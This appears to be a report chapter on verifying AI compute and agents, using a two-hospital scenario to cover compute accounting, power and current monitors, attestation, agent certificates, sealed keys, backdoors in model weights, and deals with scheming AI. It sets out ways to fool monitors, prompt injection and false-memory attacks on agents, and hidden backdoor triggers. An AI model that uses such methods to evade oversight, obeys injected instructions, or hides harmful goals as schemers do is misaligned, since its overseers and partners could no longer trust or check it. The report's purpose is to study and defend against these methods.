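The staff layers rely on many people being involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Because a government may be monitoring its employees' messages, Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The staff layers would weaken if AI systems took over much of the research and fewer people knew what a cluster was doing.

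### Recomputing declared work

To check declared work, the verifier can rerun parts of it, much as Leeds could replay a model's answer. The states would do this on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides guard:

1. The prover declares its training code, its data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.
2. The verifier supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The prover controls the room around them and limits what information can leave, perhaps to a single yes or no.
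3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and reruns the training between them.
4. It accepts the declaration if each rerun ends close enough to the later checkpoint.

The verifier also has to know that the prover has supplied the original data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that the prover's hardware produce cryptographic commitments during the original computation. A neutral data centre that both sides oversee would later check the data against those commitments.

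A prover might still submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data, or splice together parts of different training runs. Verifiers can make this harder by requiring the data to be in random order and testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on.

A prover could also hide extra work by making its declared work seem to need more chips than it does. It could declare the same job twice, or add useless calculations to its code and never run them. Looking for near-duplicates should expose the repeated job, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to detect.

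### Compute accounting

*Compute accounting* compares the computation a cluster did with the amount its declared work required. If the two match closely, there is little room for anything else. One version counts the hours that chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, so the verifier has to estimate the best utilisation possible for each kind of work.

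An illustrative example shows how much depends on that estimate. A cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The verifier believes that training can reach 40 per cent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days the prover declares a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what the whole cluster would do at that rate, and the accounts balance. But the prover's engineers have secretly reached 42 per cent. The declared run then takes up only about 95 per cent of the chip-hours, and the remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 500 chips. At the verifier's assumed rate they can do

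500 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly thirteen times this amount. At the same rate, the prover would need more than three years to match GPT-4's training, although better algorithms could shorten that time. Accounting with a 5 per cent error therefore limits secret training but does not rule it out.

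Running an existing model takes far less compute than training one. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on one server with eight chips, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the cluster. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the server could generate more than 2,000 tokens a second. Compute accounting would almost certainly not detect a model running at this scale.

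### How much work a power meter can rule out

The verifier could also estimate the total from the cluster's electricity use, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on NVIDIA's A100 chips. The energy per operation varies with the number format and the numbers themselves, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. A declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51.

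A cheat can run its declared work at the cheap end of this range and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The total still looks like honest work at the expensive end. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. With the measured values, and counting hidden work as a multiple of the same capacity, the energy reading leaves room for at most

2.14h + 0.26.

The second term comes from uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it is idle. Hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast, that limit is

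2(1 − h).

The two limits meet at 1.16, when h is 0.42. A power meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip could do if it ran 16-bit work for the whole period.

This is an upper bound that assumes the cheater gets the best value of every quantity at once. With a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work, the cheater hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case. On the illustrative cluster, that is still the peak output of 590 chips.

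Total power also doesn't reveal what kind of work a machine is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### Leaving no room for a second program

An older approach is to keep a machine so busy that a second program cannot run unnoticed. SWATT, a method published in 2004 for small embedded devices, does this with a timed test. The verifier sends the device a random number, which determines the order in which the device reads its memory to compute a checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can compute the correct checksum itself.

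A device that has replaced part of its memory with another program can keep a copy of the overwritten part elsewhere. But before each read it has to check whether to use the copy, and this takes time. If the normal procedure uses 20 instructions per read and the check adds two, a ten-second test takes eleven seconds. Pioneer, published in 2005, extended timed tests to ordinary computer processors. The verifier needs to know the exact processor and its speed, and must make sure that the machine can't pass the work to a faster one.

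*Proofs of secure erasure* fill the memory instead. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, then asks for the data back, or for a checksum that depends on all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has to overwrite whatever it held before. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI clusters, run through network taps. Filling the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips would take about six seconds at 100 gigabytes a second. However, the operator could reload a hidden model from disk as soon as the test ended, unless the verifier also filled the disks. The cluster also can't do its normal work while its memory is full.

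Hard puzzles could use up processing time in the same way. If a machine has capacity A and the agreed program needs B, the verifier demands enough solutions to take up the remaining A − B. One suitable puzzle is finding an input whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros, which takes many attempts to solve but only one to check. Suppose the agreed program uses 6,000 of the 10,000 chips and puzzles occupy the other 4,000. If the prover can solve them 15 per cent faster than the verifier thinks, it frees more than 500 chips. Even when the method works, it wastes the electricity used by the 4,000 chips.

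All these methods require accurate knowledge of the other side's hardware. A timed test fails if the processor is faster than the verifier believes, and a memory test fails if the machine has extra memory. An undeclared machine defeats them all, because it can run the hidden model while the declared machine passes the test, or solve puzzles for the declared machine.

### Machines that nobody declared

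Verifiers could look for undeclared machines by tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample, with help from cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers. Chips already in use are a problem because inspectors would have to trace their locations and owners retrospectively, and by one estimate NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

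Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. A state could build underground or under water to avoid detection, but few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and their staff could become informants. A state could also divide the work among many small sites, which are harder to spot from above.

Baker and colleagues also consider chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. An undeclared cluster would soon become useless unless its owner could break the lock. Preventing that is hard when the owner is a state that can take the chips apart in private.

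### A measuring device that both sides trust

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the design. One solution is to put the detector behind an *information barrier*, which shows only a result, such as a green or red light. Neither side wants the other to have unsupervised access to the device, because the host could rig it to show green for any object and the inspector could rig it to secretly record the measurement.

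Network taps and power sensors raise the same concerns in an AI data centre, where they could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design that every party uses and has examined. The host could scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and physically limit what the rest can transmit. The inspector could use suppliers it trusts and seal the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering.

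Even a trustworthy device needs a reference to compare its readings with. In one type of warhead inspection, the inspector compares each object with a *template*, a warhead already accepted as real, and the hard part is establishing that the template is authentic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a prototype that monitors an AI chip.

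Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded it doing permitted work: reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle. A detection program learned the patterns in these recordings, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. In a day of tests, he hid 188 periods of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among permitted work. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one chip and a tiny language model with 168 million weights, and the methods of hiding training did not adapt to the detection program.

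The results were much worse when the reference recordings included training. The monitor set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training, 90 seconds in all, detection of the best-disguised training run fell from 100 per cent to zero. Permitted work set off no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning from those. Undisguised training still triggered the alarm more than 99 per cent of the time, so testing the monitor with it would not have exposed the fault either. The verifier therefore has to make sure that the chip does nothing else during the reference recording, which is a smaller version of the exclusivity problem.

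### What states could use now

Baker and colleagues say the staff layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects, then attempts by top security experts to break the systems, and only then mass production. With one sensor or tap per chip, states would need millions of devices. They could use fewer, such as one per server rack, but the accounts would be less precise.

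Harack thinks existing confidential computing is good enough to start verifying commercial AI. He cites a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data. He would not rely on this technology against a determined effort by the United States or China. He estimates that a more robust system needs "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

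*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity the treaty's inspectors cannot verify with sufficient assurance. The shutdown must then be continually confirmed by inspectors or other approved methods. Checking that a chip is off is simpler than working out what a running chip is doing, but the owner loses the chips' legitimate uses, and inspectors still have to know where all the chips are.

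## AI agents that run inside attested hardware

States that agree to limit AI mainly need to know which models a cluster trains or runs. Leeds needs to know more about York's server, because an *agent* will order or cancel the pumps, and the model is only one part of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three parts. The model works out what to do next. The *harness* is the software that repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The *scaffold* gives the model tools, memory and other services.

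### Same weights, opposite behaviour

Suppose York sets up two agents with identical copies of an open-weight model. One has the system prompt "Keep every agreement with a partner hospital", and the other has "Always buy at the lowest price available today". On Friday morning a rival supplier offers pumps for $3 less. The first agent orders 500 pumps from the manufacturer, as agreed, and the second cancels. The hash of the weights is the same for both, so Leeds can't use it to tell which agent York is running.

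York could also make the first agent cancel without changing its prompt, by adding a false note to its memory that Leeds has dropped out. An outsider could hide an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. At a high temperature, the agent might order in one run and cancel in the next. If the harness sends its questions to a hosted model, the provider could switch models without York knowing.

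In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested an attack that adds a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt. They ran it on agents built on five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which are well behind today's best. With no defences in place, the attack succeeded in 73 per cent of trials.

Remote attestation reports what the hardware loaded at startup. How much of the agent this covers depends on where York keeps each part:

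| Part | What a startup measurement can cover | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, if the measured software checks its hash | Nothing, unless the software can load another file |
| System prompt | The text, if York stores it with the measured software | Anything the harness adds or replaces |
| Tools | The list of tools and the code that calls them | Tools the agent gains while running; the services behind them |
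| Memory | The starting contents | Every later entry |
| Retrieved text | At most the addresses it comes from | The text itself |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and other fixed values | The random numbers; any setting a request can override |
| Remote model | The address the agent calls | The model that answers |

York can reduce what changes by building a harness that has a fixed list of tools, ignores requests to change settings and starts every job with an empty memory. If Leeds read the harness's source and found no tool for cancelling orders, the startup measurement would be good evidence that the agent can't cancel them. But such an agent also can't learn from past orders or use a new supplier's website.

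Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can show which source a program got its data from, but not that the data are correct. If the agent fetches the price over an encrypted connection to the manufacturer's own site, York can't substitute a different price. A stock level from York's database would still be an unverified claim by York.

### Negotiating over a secret

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses agents in a TEE to solve an old problem in economics. An inventor has to explain an invention to get an investor's money, but once the investor knows how it works, the investor no longer needs to pay.

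In their model, an invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it. Without the buyer, the seller could make α₀ω from it, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. If the seller discloses the whole invention and the buyer pays a price P, the buyer gains ω − P. A buyer who takes the idea without paying gains ω, which is more. The seller expects this and discloses nothing, so the seller gets α₀ω and the buyer gets nothing.

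The TEE makes disclosure depend on a deal:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
3. If both agents accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either agent walks away, the TEE deletes the whole session.

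Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally, which gives a price of

P = ω(1 + α₀)/2.

If an invention is worth $1 million and the seller could make $400,000 from it alone, α₀ is 0.4 and the price is $700,000, which leaves each side $300,000 better off than without the deal. The paper's main theorem is that if the TEE is secure enough and the agents faithfully serve their owners, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price.

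The agents can also make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. In an example where the seller's share is 60 per cent, the buyer still profits on average until payment errors reach 0.6, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. Without the budget limit, the profit disappears at 0.4. These errors are random, but a seller who hid instructions to the buyer's agent in the description of the invention could push every error in the same direction.

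This design avoids two of the problems that Leeds has with York. As with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, other programs don't matter, because they never receive the secret. And the agents only have to stay unchanged until the session ends.

The harder requirement is the security of the TEE. For valuable inventions, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that a thief would need a certain number of pieces. Providers who collude share the value of the invention but risk a penalty if someone detects the breach. The secret is safe if their expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty, which limits the value a seller can safely disclose. A seller with a more valuable invention should disclose only a part worth up to that limit.

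That argument works only if there is a real chance of detection. Stephenson and colleagues wrote before the TEE.fail attack, and a host who steals a key from its own machine may never be caught. Their paper does recommend adding safeguards against physical access. Splitting the secret across TEEs also gives only limited protection, because the buyer's agent has to judge the whole invention. Unless the TEEs can compute jointly on the pieces, the TEE where the agents negotiate has to hold all of them.

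### What the agent knows about its surroundings

A language model does the same calculation inside a TEE as outside, so an agent can learn where it is running only from the text it is given. Bottazzi and Park (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026) became interested in this after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. They had expected language models that could negotiate under NDAI rules to form more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

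They then had ten models play the seller's agent for ten inventions, 2,000 runs in all, and used another model to score how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no TEE and 0.45 when it said there was one. When the agent could also call a tool that reported a successful attestation, the average hardly changed, at 0.47, but it fell to 0.09 when the tool reported a failure.

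All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation, but a successful one had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71 per cent, as if any mention of attestation had made it suspicious. Bottazzi and Park treat disclosure as a measure of a model's confidence in its environment, which may not hold for every model. They also simulated the attestations, so every "successful" one was false, and the models had no way to detect this.

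It seems safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the signature on an attestation report and withhold secrets from the agent until the check succeeds.

### What identity standards certify

The hospitals' agents run on their own hospitals' servers and communicate over a network, so Leeds also has to know whom it is dealing with. Most of the standards for identifying agents treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning one running process. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged a framework called SPIFFE to be the most mature of these. To use it, York would run an identity service that examines a process before giving it a short-lived certificate. The service can check which user account the process runs under and which packaged copy of the software it came from, so a rogue process on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it. The payments company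 Block uses SPIFFE with related standards in production.

The certificate shows Leeds that York's identity service recognised the process. It doesn't cover the weights or the system prompt, and York controls the service. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account, shows that someone authorised the agent to use certain services. It works well for one step of delegation, but no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace a request back to the person who authorised it.

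A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has each agent publish an *Agent Card* that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The publisher can sign the card, which proves who published it but not that its description is true. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, add that delegating work through A2A provides no cryptographically verifiable accountability. A draft that combines several of these standards into one design for AI agents still had "TODO Security" in place of its security section when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

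Many organisations don't yet use even these basic tools. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent give agents their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys, which can make it impossible to tell which agent did what.

### Certificates bound to tools

Zhou proposes a certificate that stops being valid when an agent's abilities change. He separates three guarantees:

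- *Capability integrity*: the agent's credentials cover its model and every tool it can use, and any change requires new approval from a person or organisation.
- *Behavioural verifiability*: others can check that the agent ran the computation it declared.
- *Interaction auditability*: every exchange leaves a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

He argues that hardware attestation provides only the second. The startup measurement misses tools the agent gains later, and a report on one machine doesn't record what several agents said to each other. Missed tools are a problem only if the harness can load new ones, but many agents now discover tools as they work, and Zhou's certificate is meant for those agents.

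The certificate names the model and contains a hash of the tool list, with each tool's version, code hash and permissions. Before granting access, a verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and refuses if the two hashes differ. Zhou leaves memory and conversation out of the hash because they change constantly and would keep invalidating the certificate. The check would therefore not detect York's false note about Leeds.

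Some tools also limit what the hash can verify. The hash covers only the public description of a closed-source tool, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash. If a tool lets the agent write and run its own programs, the hash identifies the tool but not what the agent will do with it. The agent could, for example, write a program that cancels the order.

Zhou tested the design against seven attacks on a team of five agents that used real Claude models. The checks caught all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. They added about 10 milliseconds to a job that took a minute. Comparing certificates with the agents' declared set-up caught five of the attacks, including an added tool and a cheaper Claude model in place of the approved one. Checking the log exposed a sixth, a changed record. In the seventh, an agent with valid credentials returned text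 that the attacker had written, and only replaying the model revealed it. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, so the result shows that the checks work as intended but doesn't rule out that a determined attacker could get around them.

He leaves hardware attestation for future work, which is the main gap for Leeds. York would run the software that lists its agent's current tools, so York could add a tool and keep submitting the approved list. If a TEE also measured that software, York could no longer change it unnoticed. Certificates and attestation work best together, because attestation makes the tool list credible and the certificate covers changes after startup.

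### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain add the system prompt to the list of things to check. Before an agent acts, their software compares the agent's model, one important tool and a hash of the prompt with approved versions. It also checks the caller's certificate and each attempt to read or write data.

They tested this in a simulation of eight organisations, each with a team of agents for university tasks such as admissions and financial aid. The attack tests used two of the organisations and 14 kinds of attack. With all the checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent, and normal tasks succeeded about as often as before. The comparison with approved versions stopped every swapped model, altered tool and altered prompt. Without it, nothing stopped the swapped models, because a substitute still performs the assigned task. Instructions hidden in data still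 succeeded about half the time, since none of the checks tests for them.

The simulation doesn't test Leeds's problem. All eight organisations and the software that checks agents run in a single process on one computer. Nguyen and Husain point out that signed reports would add nothing there, because no untrusted party produces the measurements. Also, the organisation that receives a request checks its own agent's set-up, not the caller's.

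Nguyen and Husain have separately released a package that does check the caller. York's certificate authority would put the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and York's server would send a signed report of the current set-up with every request. Leeds would compare the report with the token. This would catch an employee who changed the prompt without permission, as long as the server reports the set-up accurately. But York controls the server that signs the reports, so it could sign a false one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and say that hardware attestation could help, but they have not built it, and their test results don't come from the package.

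The log has a similar weakness. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a change in the middle breaks the chain, but the software doesn't detect entries deleted from the end. York could cancel on Friday and then remove the last entry.

The rules on writing data are more useful to Leeds because the organisation that owns a database enforces them itself, so they don't depend on the caller's honesty. The manufacturer could do this with its order system.

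### When the code is private

So far Leeds has been able to read York's harness and prompt. York may have good reasons to keep them private, since the prompt could contain the highest price York would pay. If it does, Leeds could not tell from the hash in York's attestation report whether the program keeps agreements.

York could use zero-knowledge proofs to establish particular facts about the code. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The buyer thinks it is a forklift, pays, and receives an elephant. Every proven statement was true, but the buyer couldn't see the whole product and so didn't know what else to ask.

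A reviewer inside a TEE could see the whole program without revealing it to Leeds. The buyer's agent in an NDAI negotiation already does something similar, since it reads the invention and only its decision leaves the TEE. For the hospitals, the procedure could look like this:

1. York and Leeds agree on a reviewing model, its instructions and a question, such as "Can this agent cancel the order after Leeds has confirmed?"
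2. A TEE loads the reviewer, and both hospitals check its attestation.
3. York sends its code to the TEE in encrypted form.
4. The reviewer reads the code and answers yes or no.
5. The TEE signs a statement that contains the answer, the question, and the hashes of the code and the reviewer.
6. On Friday, Leeds asks York's server for a new attestation report and checks that the code has the same hash.

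Leeds no longer has to read the code, but it has to trust the judgement of the reviewer, which is a language model. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the best model was wrong about one in eight short game strategies, even though nobody had written them to deceive it. York can also write its code to deceive the reviewer and add comments claiming that the dangerous part never runs. In Nguyen and Husain's tests without defences, two of the models never resisted instructions hidden in data, while another resisted 93 per cent of the time, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

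York could also submit different versions of a bad program until the reviewer approves one. If the reviewer wrongly approves 2 per cent of bad programs and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The TEE could limit the number of submissions, but if the reviewer is an open-weight model, York can test versions on its own copy first.

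Leeds needs a limit too, because every answer reveals something. If York's highest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it exactly.

Even a careful reviewer can understand only part of a language-model agent. It can inspect the harness, the prompt and the list of tools, but it can't interpret the weights. The reviewer could also run the agent on test cases inside the TEE, but that helps only if the agent can't tell the tests from real orders.

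## Promises AI systems make about what they will do later

Suppose York's server passes every check on Monday. The server is in a guarded data centre, its attestation report is genuine, and Leeds has read the harness and the system prompt. York's identity claim is true on Monday, but its promise is about what it will do on Friday.

A common argument for optimism about advanced AI systems is that they could avoid damaging conflicts by reading each other's code, as players do in program games. Research on those games rarely discusses how a system would get evidence that the code it reads is the code the other is running. Systems far more capable than people may solve this in ways people can't foresee, but they might also find new ways to deceive each other, and nobody knows which ability would prove stronger.

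A system could let the other side read its code and weights directly on the machine running it. This would be good evidence about that machine, but the program on it could be a modified copy of a more powerful system, or one of many copies, some of which stay switched off until a certain date. Inspection is also risky for a system that has no copies elsewhere.

### If the program changes before Friday

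York's administrators can stop the agent, replace it or restore an earlier version. Leeds can't prevent this, but the hospitals can arrange for a replacement to have no authority. Some TEEs offer *sealing*, in which the chip derives an encryption key from its own secret and the program's hash. Only the same program on the same chip can then decrypt what the program stored. The hospitals could use it like this:

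1. On Monday the agent creates a signing key inside the TEE and sends the manufacturer the matching public key with an attestation report.
2. The manufacturer agrees to accept York's orders and cancellations only with that key's signature.
3. The agent seals the signing key and stores it on York's disk.
4. If York installs a new version on Wednesday, the chip derives a different encryption key, and the new version can't read the signing key.

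Unless a signing key is tied to specific code, a signature reveals little about the program that produced it. Hawkins (2026) points out in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that a key works just as well for a secretly modified agent as for an honest one.

Sealing doesn't keep the agent running. If York switches off the server, nobody orders the pumps. Sealing protects promises not to act better than promises to act, because a server that is off can't cancel anything either. York's agent could therefore sign Friday's order on Monday and leave it with the manufacturer. York would then need a signed cancellation to withdraw the order, and the agent has no tool for writing one.

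York could also restore an old version of the agent by copying the disk after the agent creates its key but before it agrees to anything, then putting the copy back on Thursday. The program has the same hash, so the chip unseals the key, but the agent has no record of its agreement with Leeds. A counter that only goes up can prevent this. The agent raises it with every agreement and refuses to start if its stored records show a lower count than the counter. The counter has to be kept in protected hardware or by someone else, such as the manufacturer, so that York can't reset it.

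A program that nobody can update also keeps its bugs. The agent could have a rule for passing its key to a new version, for example only if both hospitals have signed that version, or only after seven days' notice. The notice period would stop York from announcing a new version on Monday and using it by Friday, but it would also delay security fixes by a week. Some TEEs can instead seal data to the developer's signature, so that any version the developer signs can read it. This makes updates easy, but gives Leeds no protection if York is the developer. If York extracts the agent's signing key with an attack like TEE.fail, it can sign without the agent.

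### Other agents with the same owner

Every cancellation has to go through the manufacturer, so the sealed key also stops York's other agents, or a purchasing manager who phones, from cancelling the order.

Many promises have no such bottleneck. Suppose York's agent promises that York won't bid against Leeds in an auction for scarce ventilators. Another York agent could still bid, or York could hire a company to do it. Accounting for York's spare computing power wouldn't help, since a bidding program needs very little. The agent can give evidence about its own conduct, but a contract would bind York whichever program or employee placed the bid.

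### Backdoors in known weights

Leeds also needs the behaviour claim. Suppose a model decides whether York keeps or cancels an order, and Leeds has the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trained such a model could have hidden a *backdoor* in it. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can flip the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. Their results concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as "keep" and "cancel".

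Their first theorem covers inspectors who can only test the model. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Every training procedure then has a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from the original. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the model's answer. A rival supplier's quote could contain a signature in digits that look unimportant, and York's model would cancel. Leeds can't forge signatures, so it has practically no chance of finding even one input that triggers the backdoor. Having the weights wouldn't help it find one, though an inspector might notice the checker.

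The second theorem covers inspectors who see everything, but only for one type of network, known as random Fourier features. For an input x, the network computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to x then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the sign of the whole sum. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one, even if it is given all the weights and the training data. For inputs made of d numbers, the trigger changes about d^ε of them, where the trainer can choose any ε above zero.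 Ignoring constant factors, ε = 1/4 means changing ten numbers out of 10,000.

York could even prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply those numbers, or that several servers generate them together. Further training is less reliable, because they show that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and gradient descent (the usual training method) doesn't change it. Adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers removes triggers that are much smaller than the noise. But if York knows how much noise Leeds will add, it can plan a larger trigger.

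The second theorem doesn't cover language models, whose developers train all the weights with many steps of gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of hidden backdoor can survive such training. But under their assumptions, no efficient inspection method can work for every kind of network.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to get an equally accurate recogniser. If the trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine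 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with a simple secret rule, and both stayed at chance with a cryptographically hard one.

This doesn't help Leeds much before Friday. York trains its own model, so it can also tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either case. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which usually come from attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from an investigation after something has gone wrong.

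Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, can help search for triggers, the inputs that set off a backdoor. *Trigger inversion* methods look for them by following the network's gradients or examining its internal values. In one of Kaneko's experiments, examples labelled by such a method were enough to reconstruct trigger rules of moderate complexity, though harder rules required more examples. As of 2026, an auditor with these tools may find a backdoor, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model will behave as promised.

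### When the verifier is an AI system

An AI system judging a promise learns about the case from inputs that its operator controls. It can ask a tool to check a signature, but the operator can change "invalid" to "valid" before the model reads the result. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, the models couldn't detect that the successful attestations were invented. A model could in principle work through the arithmetic of a signature check in writing, but it would still need the right public key, which it can get only from its training or its input. This is a minor problem for Leeds's agent, because Leeds wants it to be well informed, but a much more serious one when the operator is making the promise.

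One reply is that many independent observations are hard to fake consistently. An AI system with access to the internet, cameras and robots could explore the world and look for contradictions. If each observation has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a deception, the chance that 100 independent observations all miss it is only 0.6 per cent.

However, the observations are not independent if one operator can edit all of them. The operator can also restart the system with no memory of the failed attempt and try again. In the same example, an operator who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cameras also have limits, since they can show that pumps have arrived but not what two parties meant by an agreement or whether a series of actions broke it. The reply is strongest for a system that keeps its memory and has sources of information outside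 its operator's control.

### Promises from people to AI systems

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers promises that developers might make to *schemers*, AI systems that hide harmful goals and act strategically to advance them. The essay defines an early schemer as one with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one. The developer might offer to pay it for revealing its goals, reporting security holes and no longer sabotaging safety research. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a powerless agent with no way to cooperate can only act uncooperatively.

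According to Redwood Research, the main obstacle is that people may struggle to make such promises credible. AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't enforce a contract in court. By default, a system also forgets the negotiation, while the developer keeps whatever it learned. Some researchers also train models on invented documents to give them false beliefs, so a well-informed model has reason to doubt any offer.

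*Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* raises the more general objection that for every honest offer there is a deceptive one that gets the same behaviour from the AI system while giving up less, so the system has no reason to believe the honest one. A commenter on the post suggests that a long record of kept promises could build trust, though the record would give less reason for trust if the relationship were likely to end soon after the stakes became large.

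Redwood Research suggests giving the money to a foundation whose trustees have to serve the AI system's interests. The system would then mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the developer. Most of the money would stay in escrow until investigators with better tools could use stored weights and records to determine whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research also suggests that developers agree never to lie in a prompt that contains a marker only they can produce. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a developer could train a model on fake honesty passwords, so that outsiders couldn't prove their identity to it. The model also learns about the foundation from training data and prompts, both of which the developer controls.

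A developer could write its promise as a program, for example one that sets out exactly when it will lift restrictions on a model. The model could read the program and perhaps prove that it has no bugs, but two cryptocurrency disasters show why it would need to know more. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program, and took about $50 million. The Ethereum community then changed the blockchain's rules to return investors' money, so people could still overrule the code. In 2022 the Terra currency lost about $45 billion in market value in less than a week without a bug, because its program didn't guarantee that anyone would want to hold the currency. The model would also have to know that the developer's servers run the program it was shown, which is the same thing Leeds has to know about York.

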